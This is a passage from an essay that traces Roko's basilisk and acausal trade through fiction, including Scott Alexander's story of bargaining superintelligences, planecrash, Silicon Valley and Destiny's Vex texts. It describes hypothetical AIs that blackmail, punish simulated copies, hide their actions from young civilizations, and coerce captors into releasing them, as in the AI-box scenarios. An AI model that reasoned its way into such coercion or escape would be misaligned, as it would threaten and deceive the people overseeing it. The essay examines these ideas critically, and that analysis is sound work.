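| Every star is worth the same, but fighting destroys a fifth of them | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the first row the machine gains nothing by agreeing. The commenter aphyer noticed this, and added that such a machine would prefer a 50.001% chance of filling the universe with paperclips to a certainty of filling half of it. The bargain works only if the machines have diminishing returns, if a war would use up resources, or if they can pursue their goals with fewer resources together than apart.

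The machines must also keep their promises, and readers of *The Demiurge's Older Brother* disagreed about whether one AI could prove to another that it would. One reader thought the deal required verifying source code, and foresaw an arms race between machines that lie and machines that detect lies. Another replied that people train AIs rather than program them, so there would be no readable promise to inspect. Alexander avoids the problem by having 9-tsiak negotiate with a partner inside its own mind, where it can see everything.

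### The demand from a machine that may never exist

Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the biological civilization that will one day build Older Brother, in case it does not exist yet. 9-tsiak refuses, saying that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother answers that if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared Older Brother's creators. 9-tsiak objects that by then Older Brother will be safe and have no reason to carry out the threat.

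This is the objection that the punishment comes too late, which people also raise against Roko's basilisk. Older Brother responds by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about someone stranded in a desert. A driver who can tell whether people are lying offers them a lift to town in return for payment on arrival. A selfish causal decision theorist would not pay once safely in town, so the driver leaves them to die. The driver rescues only someone who would pay even after paying can no longer help them. Older Brother likewise claims to be an algorithm that acts as if its choices could determine whether it ever exists.

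The comparison is weaker than Older Brother makes it sound. The driver can see the hitchhiker, but 9-tsiak has only its generic model of what a future machine might do. A commenter called Loquat objected that any AI considering this problem already exists, so it doesn't need to secure its own creation. It could make peace with the superintelligences it meets and conquer every civilization that hasn't built one yet. Carrying out Older Brother's threat might also be dangerous, because a machine that had seized those civilizations' resources could be stronger than its punisher.

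Another commenter recognized the threat as "much more of a Roko's Basilisk type situation". The threat avoids one of the main weaknesses in Roko's argument, because the victim is a superintelligence rather than a human trying to imagine one. But 9-tsiak gives in, whereas Yudkowsky's advice in 2010 was to ignore acausal blackmail. A reader called sidereal sided with Yudkowsky, commenting "I don't negotiate with counterfactual terrorists." Alexander could have written the story without the threat. If every possible superintelligence gains from a general rule that protects young civilizations, Older Brother could have proposed a trade like the one between possible worlds that Nesov described in 2009.

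9-tsiak also has to hide its engineering from young civilizations, in case the sight of vanishing stars changes their religion and therefore the values of the AI they build. A commenter called Seth found this arbitrary. An AI whose creators had been influenced by vanishing stars would owe its existence to those stars, just as Older Brother would owe its existence to being left alone. There is no reason in the argument to favor one possible AI over the other.

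The story ends in 2114, when a man called Alban asks Earth's own superintelligence, the Demiurge, about the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no sign of aliens when there are so many stars. He asks what happened to them all, and the Demiurge answers, "I DID". It is only sixty years old, but other machines have hidden themselves for billions of years because they expected something like it to exist. Alexander took this mechanism from decision theory. The Demiurge explains itself with a closing joke about God not needing to exist in order to save us, which comes from the novelist Peter De Vries.

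He also applied the theory to a question that the theorists' early posts had not addressed. Some readers liked the result as a solution to the Fermi paradox, while others found it less convincing as a forecast. One said that a client who ordered an AI to run a cupcake business would be annoyed to find it designing weapons against hypothetical aliens. Another replied that people who worry about AI seem "informed more by science fiction tropes and 2nd year philosophy courses" than by computer science or game theory. Critics often say this about AI fears, but here the author had put existing theory into a story.

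### From the bargain to God

On 1 April 2018, Alexander took the same reasoning further in an essay, *The Hour I First Believed*. It was both Passover and April Fools' Day, which he jokingly called the traditional times for Jewish and atheist laypeople to speculate about God. He listed the ideas he used, including acausal trade, counterfactual mugging, Armstrong's idea about simulated prison guards and Tegmark's hypothesis that every coherent mathematical universe exists.

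On that hypothesis, a superintelligence could work out from first principles which universes exist and what minds they contain, then trade with those minds. A superintelligence that wants paperclips might spare a small civilization in its own universe, while another that cares about sentient beings turns an uninhabited star into paperclips in return. Alexander thinks superintelligences would find it more efficient to merge their values than to negotiate each favor. If one had a 60% chance of winning a war against another, both could adopt a 60–40 mixture of their goals.

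Alexander then uses counterfactual mugging to argue for equal weights. A strong superintelligence might have been weak, so it should accept a pact that would have protected it in that case. If all superintelligences reason this way, they end up maximizing everyone's total welfare, which is what utilitarians think morality requires. The result is an all-knowing being that spans every possible universe and is identical to the moral law. It could reward good people when they die by continuing their minds in a simulation. Alexander compares this to Roko's basilisk, but notes that in his version you only have to be a good person.

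Several steps in the argument depend on generous assumptions. Alexander claims that joining the pact is always better, in selfish terms, than staying out, but that isn't true of a machine that cares only about its own universe, or of one that is certain to be stronger than its partners and so gains nothing from insurance. The reward after death also requires that the simulated person really be you. A commenter asked whether a perfect copy of you on the Moon would make you half as conscious on Earth. Alexander wrote that the truth might be more complicated, and because he was writing on April Fools' Day, it is hard to tell how much of the conclusion he believed.

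### When theorists cite the stories

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* defines its subject by quoting Alexander's essay and lists his story among the related posts. The phrase was already in the story, in quotation marks, so theorists may have borrowed the name, though not evidence, from fiction. LessWrong's entry on acausal trade also lists the story first among posts on the subject.

Critch's *acausal normalcy* describes a society of civilizations that each have some influence over what the whole society values. This resembles Alexander's pact, but nothing shows that Critch took the idea from him. Christopher King's *Acausal Now* (2023) argues seriously that people could bargain with aliens of roughly their own ability, and it includes a short story about an acausal market as part of that argument. King tells readers exactly which passages are fiction.

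### Threats in *planecrash*

Yudkowsky returned to fiction in 2021 with *planecrash*, a huge serial told in forum posts and co-written with the author lintamande. Keltham, a young man from a highly cooperative world called dath ilan, dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Cheliax, a country ruled by Hell. He gives its people long lectures on logic, probability and decision theory.

In one scene Keltham can't understand why teachers punish their pupils. He argues that if someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight back, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in his reply to Roko.

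Readers disagreed about whether they were meant to agree with Keltham. One thought the scene showed his mistake, because people in dath ilan had worked hard to build a society where refusing threats works, and Cheliax is not one. Another, who had read further into the serial, said the policy was a considered position and important to the plot, but that the authors had not yet fully explained it.

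A reviewer pointed out a gap in the theory. Yudkowsky wants agents to ignore threats but also to make commitments that deter attacks, and the reviewer found no mathematics in *planecrash* for telling the two apart. When the Eisenhower administration threatened nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin, American leaders could have called this deterrence, while Soviet leaders could have called it a threat and ignored it.

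*Planecrash* has also contributed to theory. A later post, also published as a paper, extended the serial's account of the ultimatum game to threats. It proposed that agents sometimes give in to threats, but not often enough to make threatening them profitable.

The baron and the countess show how this could work. The baron gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if he has to reveal the affair. If she pays with probability *r*, his blackmail earns 10*r* − 100(1 − *r*), which is zero when *r* is about 0.91. She can therefore pay nine times out of ten, and a baron who knows this will still expect to lose by blackmailing her. If one blackmails her anyway, she loses 19 on average, whereas she would lose 100 if she always refused. This policy is safer for her than Keltham's advice, provided that the baron can predict how often she pays.

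Admirers of *planecrash* recommend it as a way to learn decision theory, and say the characters' experiences teach as much as the lectures do. Other readers gave up because they found it pedantic. Yudkowsky's ideas met some resistance within the story, since lintamande wrote many of the characters who answer Keltham. But two authors who control a world can make a policy succeed in it, so its success in the story is not evidence that it would work elsewhere.

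### A satirical version

Andrew Hickey took a more mocking approach in *The Basilisk Murders* (2017), a satirical murder mystery whose title refers to Roko's argument. A murder mystery needs a culprit who can reach the victims, so the threat becomes an ordinary physical one instead of one that works only through prediction.

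## How did the basilisk reach television, games, comics and music?

Andrew Hickey had taken part in LessWrong for a while before he wrote his murder mystery. Most of the people who put the basilisk into comics, songs and television have no known connection with the forum, so their sources are harder to trace. The best evidence is an explicit mention of the basilisk, either by the creator in an interview or in the work itself. Without one, we have to judge from how closely the plot matches the argument and what we know of the creator's reading.

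Few popular versions of the basilisk keep more than one or two of the main parts of Roko's argument. Those parts are the AI's benevolence, people's ability to predict the punishment, the simulated copies, and the conclusion that nobody should build the AI.

### Two comics in November 2014

Randall Munroe's webcomic *xkcd* mentions the basilisk in comic 1450, which is about the AI-box experiment, in which an AI tries to talk its way out of confinement. A man opens the box despite his colleague's protests. The AI complains that it liked the box and frightens him into putting it back. In the hover text, the speaker says he is working to create a superintelligence that will forever torment anyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people".

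This is Yudkowsky's own objection about rival AIs, in comic form. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he responded on LessWrong with twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki, which nobody had mentioned. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites a comment of his from that discussion, dated 21 November. One reader told him his response was "not an optimal damage control strategy". He also joked that future superintelligences will simulate people who talk about the basilisk and condemn them to "an eternity of forum posts" about it.

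The next day the comics website Bleeding Cool published an interview with Fred Van Lente, who was writing a new series of *Magnus: Robot Fighter*. RationalWiki cites the interview as evidence that he explicitly based the eighth issue on Roko's basilisk. David Auerbach's article in *Slate* had come out four months earlier, so both writers could have learned of the idea there, but the timing doesn't prove that either did.

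### Grimes, Musk and a pun

In her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood", the Canadian musician Grimes named one character Rococo Basilisk, combining Roko's name with rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. She said the character is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but is also a bit like Marie Antoinette.

Her explanation makes the source clear, but she kept only the torture from the argument. She didn't say why the AI would torture the character, and she gave the name "basilisk" to its victim. On LessWrong the word had meant the dangerous idea, and it later came to mean the AI as well. A May 2018 article in The Conversation described people deciding whether to "create or stall the omnipotent basilisk".

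That article was about Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. He had thought of the same pun, looked it up online and found that Grimes had used it three years earlier. He wrote to her, and they soon appeared together at the Met Gala, a celebrity fundraiser in New York. Roko had mentioned Musk in his 2010 post, long before Musk had any public connection with the idea.

Eight years after Roko's deleted forum post, the pop star Grimes and the billionaire Elon Musk shared a joke about the basilisk. By Grimes's own account, nobody had got her pun in the three years before Musk did, so most of her audience had presumably never heard of Roko. Many more people then learned about the basilisk from news coverage of the romance, because reporters had to explain the joke.

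Grimes returned to the subject in November 2018 with "We Appreciate Power", a song in praise of AI. Its press release said that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message and be "less likely to delete your offspring". This keeps the idea of pleasing an AI before it exists, but listeners only have to play a song rather than give up all their spare income, as in Roko's version. Playing the song would help Grimes sell records, but it would not help an AI exist sooner, which was the purpose of the threat Roko described.

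### Gilfoyle asks for an email

The most widely seen version is probably in *Silicon Valley*, an HBO comedy about a start-up called Pied Piper. In "Facial Recognition", an April 2018 episode written by Graham Wagner, investors push Pied Piper's founder, Richard, into a partnership with Eklow, a company that makes AI robots. Gilfoyle, one of Richard's engineers, objects. SpoilerTV's *Silicon Valley* (2018) describes him as worried that androids will revolt and bring about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

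Gilfoyle's earlier fear came from a film, but in the same episode he changes his mind because of Roko's basilisk, which came from a forum. TheWrap's *‘Silicon Valley’ Fact Check* quotes him as saying that if the rise of an all-powerful AI is inevitable, it "stands to reason" that our digital overlords "will punish those of us who did not help them get there". He wants to be a "helpful idiot", and he asks Richard to confirm his help by email "so that our future overlords know that I chipped in".

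Gilfoyle names the basilisk, so we know where Wagner's idea came from, but not which account of it Wagner had read. It was probably a retelling, because Gilfoyle assumes that the AI is inevitable and concludes that he should help, whereas Roko had wanted to stop people from building it.

Part of the original reasoning remains: Gilfoyle works out the AI's policy for himself, without receiving a threat or anything else from the future. The email doesn't change this, because Roko's AI could also have used old records to find out who had given money.

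Gilfoyle never explains why the AI overlords would bother to punish anyone, so viewers will probably assume a familiar reason, such as that new rulers reward the people who backed them. His email is therefore closer to Julie's joke in Egan's *Crystal Nights* about flattering anyone who might become God.

Gilfoyle's bargain also looks much more reasonable than Roko's because complying requires so little. Suppose the punishment would be as bad for you as losing $1 billion. By the calculation used earlier for Pascal's wager, you should comply if the chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping, minus the chance of one that punishes them for helping, is greater than the dollar cost of complying divided by $1 billion.

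| What you do | Cost to you | How much likelier the first AI must be |
|---|---|---|
| Give up $100,000 of spare income | $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Do work your employer already pays for, and ask for an email | $10 | 1 in 100 million |

Someone who would never give $100,000 because of such a speculative threat might still ask for the email, just as people avoid walking under ladders. But making the demand easier to meet doesn't help if the AI with the opposite demand is at least as likely.

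The rest of the episode gives a reason to fear an AI with the opposite demand. Once Richard connects Eklow's robot, Fiona, to the outside world, she learns that her maker, Ariel, has been abusing her, according to The Game of Nerds' *Silicon Valley Facial Recognition* (2018). She sends Richard the same plea for help seven times before Ariel crashes the system to silence her. In the next episode an investor has her taken apart for spare parts, which The A.V. Club's *In the world of Silicon Valley hope is in short supply* calls one of the show's "darkest turns yet". A future AI that cared about Fiona could treat Gilfoyle's email as proof that he had worked with her abuser.

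Morrow writes in *'Silicon Valley,' Season 5, Episode 5* that whether future AI overlords will punish us is central to the episode. That is true of Gilfoyle's storyline, but the AI that appears on screen doesn't punish anyone, and Richard's problem is what he owes her.

### Other works that name it

Several lesser-known works also use the basilisk's name, which shows that their writers had heard of it, but not that the stories use the argument. A play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran at the Capital Fringe Festival in Washington, D.C., in July 2018. Michael Blackbourn wrote two stories, *Roko's Basilisk* and *Roko's Labyrinth*, whose main character, according to RationalWiki's editors, combines Roko and Yudkowsky. The webcomic *Questionable Content*, set in a world where people and AIs live side by side, has a character called Roko Basilisk.

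The role-playing sourcebook *Night Horrors: Enemy Action* (2018) develops the basilisk further. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a character using the name Rossum belongs to an AI research association founded by a high-school dropout with "more money than sense". Rossum presents her colleagues with a thought experiment about a future AI: "What if it resented us for not creating it fast enough?" Several of them feel that the AI is watching them from the future, and the controversy cripples the association. The parody is so close that its writer must have known LessWrong's story as well as the argument.

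When Rossum asks about resentment, she drops the AI's benevolence and its reason for punishing people, since a resentful AI would take revenge whether or not anyone had predicted it. But Rossum secretly serves another machine. If her colleagues ever finish the AI, she plans to have it torture everyone who helped create it and spare everyone who worked against it. This is the rival AI from the Pascal's wager objection, and the researchers can't tell which kind they are building. Anyone who knew of her plan would conclude, as Roko did for a different reason, that the AI should not be built.

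The most recent example is "Plaything", a 2025 episode of Charlie Brooker's *Black Mirror* that refers to the basilisk. A games journalist becomes devoted to a colony of digital creatures in the 1990s and spends decades giving them more computing power. He could be a model supporter of Roko's AI, but he serves the creatures because he loves them, and they never need to threaten him. The torturer in the episode is an acquaintance of his who hurts the creatures for fun.

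### The captive machine in *Destiny*

The most careful treatment of the reasoning is in *Destiny* (2014), a science fiction shooting game from the studio Bungie that never mentions Roko. Much of its background story was in the Grimoire, a collection of short texts that players unlocked. In the "Ghost Fragment: Vex" texts, transcribed in Destinypedia's *Grimoire:Enemies/Vex*, four scientists on Venus study a captive machine that belongs to an alien network called the Vex.

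One of them, Chioma Esi, finds a way to see what the machine is thinking and discovers that it is simulating the research team. The simulation is so accurate that the simulated Esi is at that moment giving the same news to a simulated copy of her colleague Maya Sundaresh. The scientists realize that unless they release the machine, it can torture the copies forever.

They then discuss several objections that people raise against the basilisk. Duane-McNiadh says that the copies are not them and that they have "no causal connection" to what the copies experience. Esi replies that they must treat an identical copy's agony as their own. Their colleague Shim argues that if the machine can run one simulation, it can run many, and there is only one real team, so they are probably in a simulation already. That would worry even a selfish person. Duane-McNiadh later suggests that the copies feel nothing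 and the machine is bluffing.

Shim turns out to be right about the odds. In a later text, the team recovers 227 sets of copies from the machine. A member who thought they were equally likely to be on any of the 228 teams would put the chance of being on the real one at 1 in 228, or about 0.4%.

Sundaresh proposes that they behave as if they were real and call for help from a warmind, an AI too complex for the machine to simulate. They are almost certainly simulated, and a simulated call reaches only a simulated warmind. But Esi points out that their simulated selves are saying the same things. If all 228 teams reason alike, they will all call or all stay silent.

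Causal decision theorists who were sure they were simulated would see no use in calling. Under timeless decision theory, each team should choose as if it were choosing for all 228, so it should call. The real team will then call too, and a real warmind may be able to rescue everyone. None of the scientists explains this explicitly, but the plan depends on the same link between choices as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

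Choosing someone too complex to simulate also makes sense, since acausal threats depend on prediction. Twinfinite (2015) quotes another Grimoire text about a theory that the players' own characters, the Guardians, cannot be simulated either. Such an agent would be safe from acausal threats but also a poor partner for acausal trade.

The plan works. The real team defied the machine but still gets the copies out "untortured and undamaged". Perhaps the machine was bluffing, or the warmind acted too quickly for it. The machine may never have intended to torture anyone, since it makes no demand in the texts and the scientists infer the whole threat from the existence of the simulation.

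*Destiny* only partly passes the test of mechanism. Both sides act on predictions, but the machine has observed the team, and Esi can look into its mind. We don't learn whether the machine ran the simulation because it expected the scientists to find out and give in. Unlike Roko's AI, it is a prisoner whose goal is to get out, and nobody in the story faces punishment for failing to create it.

The *Destiny* plot is much closer to Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post of February 2010, "The AI in a box boxes you", than to anything Roko wrote. In both, an imprisoned machine could torture simulations of the people who guard it, and the guards can't be sure they aren't simulations themselves. *Destiny* came out four and a half years after that post. Players were discussing the four scientists' employer on Bungie's forum in *The Ishtar Collective* (19 October 2014). The dates therefore allow borrowing,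 and the match is too detailed to be explained by a shared mood.

There is no proof of how the idea reached Bungie. The novelist Seth Dickinson is one possible author of the Vex texts. In *About*, he says he worked on "much of the lore and backstory" for the game, and a biography in Writing Atlas' *Short stories by Seth Dickinson* credits him with much of the Grimoire. Neither page mentions the Vex texts or the basilisk. Dickinson has also said that other writers contributed a lot to another part of the lore, and that he won't name them without their permission.

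In the texts, Esi compares time travel to "the story of the merchant and the alchemist", an obvious reference to Ted Chiang's "The Merchant and the Alchemist's Gate" (2007), in which people can visit the past but not change it. The writer was therefore willing to point readers to an influence, but did not point them to LessWrong. The writer could also have found the threatened copies in Adam Elga's 2004 paper about Dr. Evil, and the argument about odds in Bostrom's work on simulation. The writer probably borrowed from LessWrong, but this is unproven.

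Some players remembered only part of the story. The scientists had concluded only that they themselves were probably inside one machine, but Twinfinite's article says the story means the whole universe is probably a Vex simulation, and it leaves out the blackmail.

### Nick Land's cult

The philosopher Nick Land published the horror novella "Phyl-Undhu" in 2014. According to RationalWiki, it features a technological cult that resembles LessWrong and a character called Alex Scott who expresses some of Scott Alexander's ideas. The cult has pushed out a member who now "wants to have not thought certain things". Roko had written much the same in December 2010, when he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

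Land had already written about the basilisk in a December 2013 blog post, "In the Mouth of Madness", where Michael Anissimov left his comment that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. In 2016 Land called Yudkowsky's furious reply to Roko "among the most gloriously gone texts of modern times". This makes the evidence for borrowing much stronger than for *Destiny*, where we don't know who wrote the text or what they had read.

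Land kept less of the reasoning, however. People in his novella can communicate with an intelligence at the end of time, so they don't have to predict it, and it can threaten them in the ordinary way. He mainly took from the basilisk the horror of having a thought you can't get rid of.

### Resemblances with no known source

RationalWiki's list of related works also includes stories that only resemble the basilisk, including two earlier *Black Mirror* episodes by Brooker. In "White Christmas" (2014), a technician forces a woman's digital copy to run her household by leaving it with nothing to do for what feels to the copy like months. The police later trick another copy into confessing to a crime. In "USS Callister" (2017), the head of a games studio copies his employees into a private game and torments the copies because the real employees have slighted him.

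Both episodes take the suffering of copies seriously, but neither depends on anyone predicting a punishment. The technician mistreats the copy to change what that copy will do, which is ordinary coercion. The studio head is taking revenge, and because he keeps his game secret, it can't influence the real employees. Brooker had evidently heard of the basilisk by the time he made "Plaything" in 2025, but this doesn't show that he knew of it eleven years earlier. Banks and others had already written about tormented digital copies independently of Roko.

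The *Doctor Who* episode "Extremis" (2017) comes closer. Readers of an ancient text kill themselves because it reveals that they are living in a simulation, which aliens are running to find out how people on Earth would respond to an invasion. Readers can confirm that they are simulated by thinking of random numbers, since everyone in the simulation comes up with the same ones. Hofstadter made a similar point with his example of schoolchildren doing the same division.

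The aliens therefore predict people's behavior by simulating them, as Roko's AI might. But they want to surprise the real Earth, so they would prefer not to be predicted themselves. The readers' suicides bring to mind the idea of deadly information, but that idea is much older than LessWrong, and there is no evidence that the episode's writer, Steven Moffat, took it from the basilisk.

### What happened to the argument

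| Work | Evidence that it borrowed | What it keeps | What it changes or drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xkcd* 1450 | Names the basilisk | Torment for failing to do something | The AI demands mockery instead of help |
| "Flesh Without Blood" | Grimes explained the reference | Eternal torture by an AI | Any reason for the torture |
| *Silicon Valley* | Gilfoyle names the basilisk | A person works out the AI's policy without a message | The AI's benevolence and its motive, the copies and Roko's conclusion |
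| *Enemy Action* | Close parody of LessWrong | Fear of an AI that doesn't exist yet | The AI is resentful, and will really punish its creators |
| "Phyl-Undhu" | Land had already written about the basilisk | Regret at having had a thought | People can communicate with the intelligence |
| *Destiny* | Detailed match, no documented route | Copies, prediction and linked choices | The machine is a captive and both sides can observe each other |
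| "Extremis" | None known | Prediction by simulation | There is no threat |
| "White Christmas" and "USS Callister" | None known | Suffering copies | Prediction has no role, and the torturers are human |

How clearly a work borrowed from the basilisk has little to do with how much of the decision theory it keeps. Grimes and Wagner certainly borrowed from the basilisk but kept very little of the theory. The writer of the *Destiny* texts may never have read Roko, yet the scientists' plan makes sense only if they treat their choice as linked to those of their copies. The *Destiny* texts explain the reasoning best, but a search for the basilisk's name alone would miss them.

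Adaptations omit the AI's benevolence more consistently than any other part of the idea. Roko needed several steps to explain why an AI that cares about people would torture them, which is too many for the few seconds Gilfoyle has in a half-hour comedy. Audiences also know what a hostile robot is, so a writer who leaves out the benevolence doesn't have to explain anything in its place.

People who explain the basilisk to the public make the same change and have to give the AI another motive. TheWrap attributes the threat to "a malevolent AI" that wants to eliminate any risk to its existence. The Conversation says the AI isn't deliberately vengeful, but tortures those who resisted its creation because this "helps to deter insurrection".

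The Conversation's motive changes which decision theory the argument needs. An AI already in power could torture its old opponents to warn anyone thinking of rebelling now. Because the warning would have causal effects, an AI that followed CDT could approve of it, and the objection that the punishment comes too late would no longer apply. But this motive gives the AI a reason to punish its opponents publicly, and much less reason to punish someone who once read a forum post and gave no money, which is the case that worried Roko's readers.

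Because the popular versions leave out the AI's benevolence, they also avoid Yudkowsky's objection that a friendly AI would not torture its supporters. Nobody claims, for instance, that Gilfoyle's overlords are friendly. But Roko's argument that the punishments would do more good than harm doesn't explain why a hostile AI would carry them out, so the audience has to accept its policy without a reason.

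The characters also respond to the threat differently from Roko. Gilfoyle does as little as he can to comply. The scientists in *Destiny* defy the machine and call for help, which is closer to Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail. Roko suggested changing the proposed design before anyone built the AI, but none of these characters tries that. It would be hard to film, because the hero would spend the story arguing about a technical proposal and, if he succeeded, the dangerous AI would never appear.
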